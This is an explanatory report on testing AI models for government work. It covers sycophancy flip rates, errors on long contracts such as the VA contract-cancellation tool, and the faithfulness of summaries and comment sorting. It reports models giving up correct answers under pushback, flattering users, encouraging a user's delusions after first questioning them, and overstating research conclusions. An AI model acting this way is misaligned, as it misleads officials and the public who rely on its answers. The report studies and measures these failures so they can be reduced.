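The flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when an official states a wrong view. Suppose testers ask 200 questions about an agency's own regulations in neutral wording, and the model gets 170 right. They then repeat those 170 with the official stating a wrong view, and 34 answers become wrong. The flip rate is 34/170 = 20%. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 17%, which understates the problem because the other 30 answers were already wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic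 agreement in language models* (2026) applies a stricter rule to multiple-choice questions. It counts only those that the model still answers correctly after the options swap places, which removes some lucky guesses.

The 20% figure may overstate sycophancy, because some answers would change by chance even if the official's view were never mentioned. The testers should therefore also ask for a second answer without stating any view. If 17 of the 170 answers turn wrong on this plain repeat, the background rate is 10%, and the official's view accounts for only the remaining 10 percentage points. If 34 turn wrong, the model is unreliable, but the test has found no sycophancy.

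In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with 11 commercial models, with and without a single line of pushback, and kept everything else identical. On some longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a background rate of up to 26%, meaning it changed its answer in that share of replays without any pushback.

Testers also need several answers to each question. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) took 20. They point out that if a model gives way a fifth of the time, its most likely response is still to hold firm. A test that looks only at that response would report a flip rate of zero.

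### Why a model that never yields also fails

A model could achieve a perfect flip rate by ignoring everything the user says. In the example, it would keep its 170 right answers under any pressure, but also its 30 wrong ones after an official had pointed out the errors. Officials often know better than the model, particularly about their own programmes. Testers should therefore also have the official state the right answers to the 30 questions the model got wrong, and report how many it corrects.

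A model that weighs a user's objections should change its answer much more often when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Huang and Zhang found both good and bad behaviour when they disputed models' answers to arithmetic problems. Under most of their politely worded challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked the calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without a challenge, and 85% to 94% of the reworked answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not show this difference between the models.

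How the user disagrees also affects how often models change their answers. In another part of the study, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The user then either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or expressed mild doubt without giving an opinion. The table shows how many percentage points each reply added to the rate at which four of the models reversed their verdict.

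| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking by how much they shifted when the user stated an opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user expressed doubt. An agency that tests models by asking "are you sure?" could therefore choose one that shifts toward an official's opinion as soon as they state it. Claude Opus 5 barely shifted in either case, so large shifts are not inevitable. But newer models are not necessarily safer, since Claude Sonnet 5 shifted much more than Sonnet 4.6 when the user stated an opinion.

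The effects were about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's verdict varied between attempts than on stories where it always gave the same verdict. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were most evenly split, the stated opinion raised the rate of reversal by 92 points. This matches the training formula's prediction that models are easiest to sway when they are unsure. A test made up of easy questions will therefore understate what happens when an official asks about a close call. Even so, for the models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories where the verdict had seemed certain, because there were so many of them.

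These are the most useful figures on recent models, but they come from tests using moral stories, arithmetic and one-line objections. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which an office might switch on. The percentages may not hold for work on statutes or evidence reviews.

Small changes to a test's wording can reverse its result. SycEval found that an objection made before the model answers causes more changes than one made afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that in the weaker rebuttals, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. When they named it in both versions and repeated the comparison in five set-ups with small open models, the early objection caused fewer changes than the later one in three of them. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14 to 50 percentage points, which suggests that "I think the answer is X" is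 riskier than "I think you're wrong".

### Tests without an agreed answer

Many questions in government have no answer key, but testers can still check whether a model's judgement changes with the user. They ask the same question each time and change what the user reveals about themselves.

In persona tests, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. Anthropic researchers first published a set of these questions in 2022, covering politics, philosophy and language research. Yang and colleagues ran the set on their three open models, which sided with the user 92% to 94% of the time, compared with about 72% for versions that had only the first stage of training. A useful version for an agency would give the model one evidence file and two user profiles, such as advisers to ministers from opposing parties. The tone may differ between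 the two answers, but the assessment of the evidence shouldn't. A model that leans the same way for both users has a political slant of its own, which is a separate problem from agreeing with the user.

Social sycophancy means protecting the user's self-image, even when the user has stated no factual belief for the model to repeat. The ELEPHANT test measures it in replies to people who ask for advice. A model grader checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Accepting the framing is the behavior most relevant to officials. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) explains that it keeps users from correcting a flawed assumption. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the finished models averaged 74% to 87% across four of the test's measures, up from 41% to 53% after the first stage of training.

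ELEPHANT also includes 1,591 pairs of stories about personal disputes, in which the second retells the first from the other party's point of view. If the model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever is speaking. The same method would work well in government. Testers could describe a permit dispute once as the applicant and once as the neighbour who objects, and see whether the model sides with both.

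Researchers often use mathematics to test whether models accept false premises, because they can prove that a mathematical statement is false. In the BrokenMath test, researchers ask a model to prove false statements. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested in 2025, tried to do so 29% of the time, according to *It agrees because you pushed back*. Policy premises are usually less clear-cut, so the rate in government work could be higher or lower.

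Sycophancy needs to be tested separately in longer conversations. All three small models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gave way more often over several rounds than after one, although two of them gave way less often to pushback without content than to a stated wrong opinion. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, in which one Claude model played the user in invented scenarios for up to 80 turns and another graded the results. The researchers concluded that every model they studied except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. In the worst cases, the model at first questioned a user's apparent delusions, then encouraged them a few turns later, after the user had ignored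 its advice.

Those models are now outdated, and the researchers warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The pattern still matters for test design, since a test that stops after one exchange would have recorded the initial pushback and passed the model. None of these conversations directly tests contextual drift. To test it, testers would need to introduce an unsupported assumption early, discuss other matters for a while, and then check whether the final summary still labels it as an assumption.

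A model's good result on one kind of sycophancy test is a poor guide to how it will do on the others. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier set of tests for behaviours including picking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions, in which the correlations between scores were below 0.3. "Sycophancy" seems to cover several loosely related habits, so an agency needs to test for the ones its own task is likely to trigger.

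### What reduces it

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to ask a question instead of stating a view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For *Ask Don't Tell*, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten matching statements. Some statements were plain claims, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and statements, and two model graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

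Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and when the wording was "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

The researchers then compared three fixes. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped somewhat, and telling it to rephrase the statement as a question before answering helped more. The best result came from having a separate model rewrite the statement and pass on only the question, presumably because the model that answered never received the user's opinion. An agency can build this step into its tool so that staff don't have to remember to phrase things neutrally.

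This evidence is limited. The topics were hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study, notes that it covered only single exchanges on questions with no clear right answer. The two graders also differed considerably in how harshly they scored. Rewording the question cannot remove opinions from the rest of the material. If the uploaded file includes a minister's speech or a draft that already reaches a conclusion, the file will still make it fairly clear what the office wants, even if the question is neutral. Rewording can also do harm if it drops a fact that the official had included along with their opinion.

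System prompts are less reliable than rewording. The plain instruction helped in the British study, but *PARROT* notes that system prompts slightly increased sycophancy in the earlier tests. An instruction to be critical may also make a model find fault with everything, which would look like independence on a flip-rate test but produce wrong answers when the official was right. Any change to the system prompt therefore needs testing both on cases where the official is right and on cases where the official is wrong.

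Ascher recommends that agencies have models give substantial counterarguments before reaching a conclusion, and describe competing schools of thought by default. The order makes sense because a model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones, so objections that come after the conclusion can't affect it. Ascher has no test results for this practice, and a model could still list weak objections and then dismiss them. He also recommends giving reviewers the prompts along with the output. Reviewers could then see, for example, that an official asked why inspections had failed rather than whether they had, though the model would be no less sycophantic.

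Developers can also change the training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that extra training on artificial examples made Google's models of the time less likely to repeat users' opinions. This worked best when the examples left out claims that the model could not judge for itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty as large as the bonus would only bring agreement back from 40% to 20%, the rate before preference training. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start earlier, when they choose the text and example conversations for training. The penalty also requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, even when it is implied. Developers have to know which beliefs are false, which is much easier for arithmetic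 than for the likely effects of a regulation.

Agencies usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask what the developer has done about sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions to ask, such as which sycophancy tests a company runs before a release, whether it will publish the results, and how it keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction. The last question seems especially worth asking after the GPT-4o update.

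### Has sycophancy distorted an official decision?

Nobody has publicly shown that sycophancy has affected a government decision. Georgetown Law's collection of harms, as of August 2025, covers mental health, money, medical advice and children, among other things, but none of its headings concerns government decisions. Ascher treats distorted rulemaking as a risk and reports no case of it. An unnamed person alleged that HUD's deregulation tool returns the answers its prompts hint at, but this remains unconfirmed. The US government found that Grok was sycophantic, but that finding is about the model's behavior and not about a decision it affected.

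This is less reassuring than it may seem, because sycophancy leaves little trace. An investigator can't begin to prove that it changed a decision without the original prompts, and would also need the documents and access to the same version of the model. They would have to rerun the task several times with neutral wording, show that the answer changed by more than chance would explain, and show that officials relied on the part that changed.

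## What goes wrong when the documents are long?

The public rarely sees the prompts behind an official decision, but ProPublica obtained the code and prompts for a tool that DOGE built in March 2025 to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. It asked experts in AI and procurement to examine them. Several of the tool's errors are typical of language models working on long documents.

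### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started at the VA on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. He put the number of contracts at 90,000, while the department's figure is 76,000.

The tool ran a model on each contract twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. The prompt included instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could provide themselves, but no explanation of how the department works or which contracts federal law requires.

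On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract. emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE's AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* quotes the line of code that makes the cut, with a comment that this is "to stay within token limits". At six characters a word, counting spaces, 10,000 characters is about 1,700 words, though ProPublica puts it at about 2,500. A 60-page contract with 3,000 characters a page has 180,000 characters, so the model would receive 10,000/180,000 = 5.6% of it, or a little over three pages.

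The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. The wrong values had at least two causes, since the tool sometimes gave the model an outdated version of the contract and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither cause fully explains why $34 million came up so often. Sorting the results by value would have revealed the repetition, and USASpending, a public database, already had the correct values.

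Lavingia accepted that the tool had flaws and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff checked contracts several times before any cancellation.

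It is unclear how much damage the tool did. The VA says it has cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of these on the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. But contracts on the list may have been cancelled for other reasons. ProPublica also reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, and complained that the list of cancellations the VA had given them was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

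Some of the errors had nothing to do with length. According to ProPublica's article, as republished by Orlando Advocate under the title *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the tool flagged contracts for the VA's office internet service, although its system prompt exempted IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care. The model treated an internet connection as several layers removed from patients. Giving it more of the contract would probably not have changed that answer, because the instructions did not specify how many layers were too many.

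Length causes errors in four main ways. The tool may cut off the relevant text, or its search may pick the wrong passages. The model may receive the right text but overlook it, or find every fact it needs but combine them badly. The context window a developer advertises can only rule out some cases of text being cut off. *ATLAS* (2026) distinguishes how much text a model accepts from what it can do with that text and from how quickly its performance falls as the text grows.

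### Text that never reaches the model

One of the flagged contracts was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model entered "not found" in every field, then labeled the contract munchable on the grounds that there was no evidence it involved direct clinical support. It treated missing text as a reason to cancel, although the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. ProPublica doesn't say whether the cut at 10,000 characters or a faulty file caused the error.

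Truncation can also cause a tool to miss contracts it should flag. The model was instructed to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion but flagged very few on those grounds. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about these topics is unlikely to be in a contract's first few pages.

Today's leading models could fit these contracts in full. At about four characters per token, a 60-page contract is 45,000 tokens, and several models accept a million. But truncation still happens in longer tasks. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as file search. When the material exceeded the model's limit, the agents lost the earliest content and had to fetch it again.

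Some tools make room for new text by having the model summarise its earlier work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that each summary can leave out details. A summary may also repeat an assumption without noting that it is one, which is one way that assumptions come to be treated as fact over a long conversation.

An agency can test for truncation without a benchmark. Testers put a different distinctive sentence on the first, middle and last pages of a document and ask the tool for each one. They should also remove the relevant pages from a contract and repeat the review. If the tool still flags the contract, it has the same fault as the VA's tool, which is that it reaches a verdict without the pages it needs.

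### The wrong passages

A retrieval tool can search the right document but miss the relevant passage. For example, if an official asks which clauses allow the department to terminate a contract early, a search for matching words can miss a clause that says the government "may discontinue performance". Searching by meaning helps, but it can still return the wrong version of a document. The VA tool didn't use this kind of search, but it caused the same problem by giving the model outdated contracts.

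*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tests models on texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires them to cite the sentences that support their answers. It finds that the models' main difficulty is finding the right passage rather than understanding it. An agency can check whether this is true of its own tool by giving the model the correct passage and seeing whether its answers improve.

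Retrieving more passages makes a search less likely to miss the answer, but the extra passages can distract the model. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer and then added others. Passages that the search had chosen lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number added. This makes sense, because a search returns passages that look relevant, which the model can confuse with the answer.

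A model has to search when a collection is too large to read at once. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins going back decades, and *LongHarness* (2026) reports that the collection has 697 documents and about 100 million tokens, a hundred times what a model with a million-token window can take in. Some questions need data from more than twenty pages. If the answer is a total, a search that misses just one of those pages will produce the wrong number.

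### Text that the model overlooks

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information best when it was near the start or end of a long input. Researchers often check for this with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide one fact (the needle) in unrelated text (the haystack) and vary the fact's position and the text's length. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says that frontier models, the most capable available, now score near the maximum on RULER, a harder set of needle tests that also includes tracking variables and counting words. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to how well a current frontier model looks up a single fact, but an agency that runs a small model on its own computers should still test for this effect.

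Needle tests are easy partly because the question often shares words with the needle. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model is asked which character has been to Dresden. To answer, it has to recall that the opera house is in Dresden and connect this to Yuki while processing thousands of words about other things.

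This is much harder for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. Frontier models would probably do much better on NoLiMa. But officials often ask about a contract in words the contract does not use, so a test whose questions copy the document's wording will overstate how well any model answers their questions.

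The basic needle test is also easier because nothing else in the text resembles the needle. In MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, the model instead receives a long conversation in which a user has made the same request several times, such as for a poem about the same subject, and has to reproduce a particular response, such as the second poem. The hardest version has eight matching items. A similar problem in government would be finding the price in the fifth amendment to a contract when eight amendments each restate the price.

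*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of misleading passages in inputs of 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy did not fall in a straight line as the share rose. Accuracy on a test with only a few misleading passages therefore can't be extrapolated to a file with many. Removing all the misleading passages would not solve the problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs lower performance even when the model retrieves the right information.

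### Facts found but not combined

Many questions that officials ask can't be answered from a single passage. An official may want to know how many of 400 contracts have a price cap, or whether complaints about a programme rose after a rule changed. The model has to find the relevant items, judge each one and combine the results, which researchers call aggregation.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregation by filling long inputs with short texts that are easy to classify one at a time, each with a date and a user number. The model has to say, for example, which category is most common, or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. Numerical answers earn partial credit, so a count that is off by one earns 0.75 of a point and one that is off by five earns about 0.24. An office that needs an exact count should therefore expect the model to be right less often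 than the score suggests.

Giving four models the correct category of every item raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Their main difficulty was therefore finding and counting the items, since they could already classify most of them correctly.

A second part of the test uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. The transcripts are closer to a messy official file because the players go off on tangents and sometimes revise what happened earlier. GPT-5 scored about 62% on single transcripts, even when researchers supplied background information about the game.

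Some of the low scores on the short texts come from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, which is about 17% of all the questions. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% overall. A refusal is safer for an office than a wrong total, but GPT-5.2 was also wrong on nearly half of the questions it attempted. It had done very well on MRCR, which tests finding one item among many similar ones, but it did not do as well at combining them.

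LongBench v2 covers a wider range of reasoning. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on single documents, sets of documents, long dialogues, code and structured data, with inputs of 8,000 to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. The format makes grading easy, but it can't show whether a model would produce a complete list by itself, because the right answer is always one of the options.

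### Results by length

The table gives scores for shorter and longer inputs, with lengths in tokens. The two MRCR rows use the version with eight matching items, and the Oolong rows use the short texts. The tests have different tasks and scoring, so scores can be compared only within the same test.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
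| MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| Oolong | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 at 8,000 | 62.4 at 128,000 |
| Oolong | GPT-5 | 85.6 at 8,000 | 46.4 at 128,000 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has come close to solving MRCR. Only ten months earlier, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at a million, according to R&D World. OpenAI measured Astra's scores itself and reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort, so an office that uses a lower setting may get worse results. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

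A newer model can also be worse with long files. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. All Things How puts that score at 78.3% and says that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, fell to 32.2% while improving at coding. An agency that upgraded because of the coding scores could have got a tool much worse at searching long files. Developers don't always publish the scores needed to detect such a drop. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports only a test of rebuilding computer programs, on which the model scored 83% at first and 93% after five rounds.

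The Oolong scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) says that frontier models have not saturated the part of Oolong with short texts.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a larger study with similar findings, tested 11 models on questions about documents of three lengths. Their scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next 80B had the smallest drop, 11.2 points, but its fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens was about 11%. Scores fell most on aggregation questions. Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93% to 61% on these, although it still scored 82% for keeping to the documents at 200,000 tokens.

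Agents have the same trouble. In LOCA-bench, most models completed more than 70% of tasks when the material was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the material grew. With longer material, frontier models were two to three times as accurate as open ones, even though several had started with similar accuracy.

### Why a high score does not mean a complete review

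A contract review usually has to find every clause of a given kind. Small error rates add up across many clauses, as they do with invented references. If a contract has 50 relevant clauses and the model has a 98% chance of finding each one, it misses one clause on average, and its chance of finding all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance of a complete list, it would need to find each clause 99.8% of the time.

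This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but they may cluster, for example in contracts with poor scans. More of the reviews would then be complete, but the incomplete ones would each miss several clauses. An agency should therefore ask what share of clauses the tool found overall and in how many test documents it found every clause. An expert must find all the clauses first to calculate either figure, because nothing in a list of 49 clauses shows that a 50th is missing.

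### The remedies and their errors

Giving the model the full text removes the risk that a search will miss relevant passages, which matters most when the answer depends on many parts of the document. When Bertsch and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the game transcripts, a version that searched for passages in up to five steps scored 16 to 18 points lower than one that read the full text. But the full text also contains material that can distract the model, and performance falls as the text gets longer.

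Retrieval does better when a few passages hold the answer. *UNREAL* found that giving a model selected passages beat giving it the full text on LOFT, a test with long inputs. This is consistent with the result on the transcripts, where most questions needed dozens of details from different places. An office could reasonably use retrieval to find a contract's end date and the full text to judge whether its terms conflict.

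Splitting and merging means running the model on each part of a document and then combining the answers. Lavingia could have stayed within his model's limit by splitting a 60-page contract into 18 parts instead of discarding 94% of it. This would have taken more time and computing, with 18 runs per pass instead of one.

The typical error when splitting a long document is to separate passages that depend on each other. A definition on page 2 may change the meaning of a clause on page 50, and a model that receives only page 50 will misread the clause. Overlapping the parts helps with sentences that run across a boundary, but not with references 48 pages away. Merging can also lose information, particularly if the model summarises each part first, and those summaries may not be faithful to the text.

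It is safer to have the model fill in one row per item, with the page number, and let ordinary software do the counting. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this could solve their short-text tasks in theory, because each text can be handled separately. The results with the categories supplied suggest it would help a lot, since much of the models' error came from counting. This method works less well when items depend on one another, as events in the game transcripts do and clauses in a contract often do.

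Running the model several times and keeping everything any run finds can catch omissions. If two runs were independent and each had a 2% chance of missing a given clause, both would miss it only 0.04% of the time, and the chance of finding all 50 clauses would rise from 36% to 98%. But the same model tends to miss the same clauses. If half of the 2% comes from clauses it misses every time, the chance of a complete list rises only to about 60%. Changing the wording of the question or using a different model for the second run makes the two runs less likely to miss the same clauses.

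Extra runs also add false alarms, because each one may flag irrelevant clauses. Keeping only the clauses that both runs flag would reduce these, but it would also drop any clause that either run misses. Two independent runs, each with a 98% chance of finding any given relevant clause, would then have only a 13% chance of finding all 50, which is worse than running the model once.

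## Can a model summarise evidence and sort public comments faithfully?

A model can misreport a document even when it has the whole text in its context window. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes a clinical trial in which two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option for that group. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, so an official who reads nothing else will think the evidence is broader than it is.

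Models also leave out whole points or put people who disagree in the same group. They sometimes sort comments into the wrong category.

### How to score a summary

The most thorough method is to split a summary into single claims and check each one against the source. If the source supports 18 of 20 claims, the summary's precision is 90%. But precision doesn't detect omissions, since a summary with one true sentence would score 100%. Someone who has read the source therefore also has to list the points that a good summary should contain, preferably before seeing the model's version. If the summary includes 12 of 16 points, its recall is 75%. The F1 score combines the two figures:

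F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this summary, F1 is 0.82. A perfect score is 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low.

Checking every claim takes a long time, so testers often use a model to do it. In a blind comparison, people grade human and model summaries without knowing which is which. This tests whether the model does as well as staff, but graders who haven't read the source may reward fluent writing over accuracy.

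### Summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. They checked whether each summary made the original conclusion broader by dropping the limits on who was studied, turning a past result ("reduced") into a present fact ("reduces"), or turning a finding into a recommendation.

The table shows how often four of the models turned a narrow conclusion into a broad one when summarising 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so the highest possible figure is 80%.

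| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely. An agency that adds such an instruction to its system prompt should test the tool with and without it. Lowering the temperature seemed to work better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. However, staff who use an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

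The percentages overstate the harm, because some of the changes are trivial. For example, the researchers counted it as a change when a summary said coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat and the original study said it "did not". They also didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

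For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, while the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'. The comparison didn't include Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a busy policy team might do worse than they did.

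### The Australian trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, tested summaries of a more typical government text in early 2024. Amazon Web Services ran the five-week trial, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. The trial used Llama2-70B to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model was prompted to give mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, with page references.

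The reviewers didn't know that AI had written any of the summaries. Riotact (2024) reports that they graded the human summaries roughly twice as highly and that the model did worse on every criterion. ASIC concluded that using the model could create more work for staff.

The trial is now mainly of historical value, since Llama 2 is several generations old. It may also have been very small. A news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* says the model received five submissions, while FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* cites an ASIC official who said around 50. The design is still worth copying, because the reviewers judged the human and AI summaries on a real task without knowing that AI was involved.

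### What a good score can hide

Sorting comments is easier to score than summarising them, because each comment either belongs in a category or doesn't. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on a proposed rule, and 500 of them raise a legal objection. The agency's tool has 90% recall, so it finds 450 of them. It also wrongly flags 285 (3%) of the other 9,500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
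|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a legal objection | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Does not | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 735 comments, of which 450 (61%) raise an objection. Lawyers will discover the 285 false alarms as they read the flagged comments, which takes time but does little other harm. The 50 missed objections are among the comments the tool didn't flag, so lawyers will find them only if they read those too.

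The tool's label is right for 96.65% of the comments, which sounds excellent. But a tool that flagged nothing at all would be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 88.4%, so kappa is (0.9665 − 0.884)/(1 − 0.884) = 0.71. The F1 score is 0.73. Both would usually count as good and are close to the scores of tools the British government already uses.

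The 50 missed objections may matter most because US agencies must answer every significant comment, and a court won't excuse a missed argument because the tool found 450 others. So the agency needs to see each argument at least once, even if it misses some of the comments that make it. If the tool has a 10% chance of missing each comment, independently of the others, it will miss an objection made by three people once in a thousand times and an objection made by one person once in ten. The lone comment may also be the hardest to classify, for example when a specialist raises the point in unusual terms near the end of a long letter.

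Spot checks don't solve this problem. The 50 objections make up about 0.5% of the unflagged comments, so a random sample of 200 has a 34% chance of containing none. Setting the tool to flag more comments works better. If recall rose to 98% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, lawyers would read 1,440 comments instead of 735, but the tool would miss only 10 objections.

### The British evaluations

The UK government has published unusually detailed tests of tools that sort consultation responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for departments, developed one called Consult. The tool proposes a list of themes for each question, policy staff edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool, CAT, on Google's Gemini models.

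| Test | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F1, tool against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, consultation on disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, 11 questions labelled in advance | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

In the Scottish test, six policy experts corrected Consult's labels (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). They left the labels on 60% of responses unchanged. On one question, Consult and the experts agreed on the top three themes but disagreed about which was the most common, so a minister who wanted to know the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the experts. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the experts counted A 250 times and B 329 times.

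Consult was also bad at recognising arguments that weren't on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 for the experts. In about a third of the cases where experts added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which the tool had applied even though the person had given a reason. This would be a serious error for a US agency that has to answer such reasons.

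Many of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult first produced and then condensed. The experts also said they sometimes used "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative responses. This suggests that some themes recorded the subject of a response but not its position. "Cost of licensing", for example, could cover both a clinic's complaint that the fee is too high and a patient's request for a higher fee to pay for inspections.

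Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a much larger test on the benefits consultation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses and left Consult's labels unchanged 73% of the time in the main phase. When two people reviewed the same response, their labels matched only 65% of the time. The evaluation concludes that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers matched each other.

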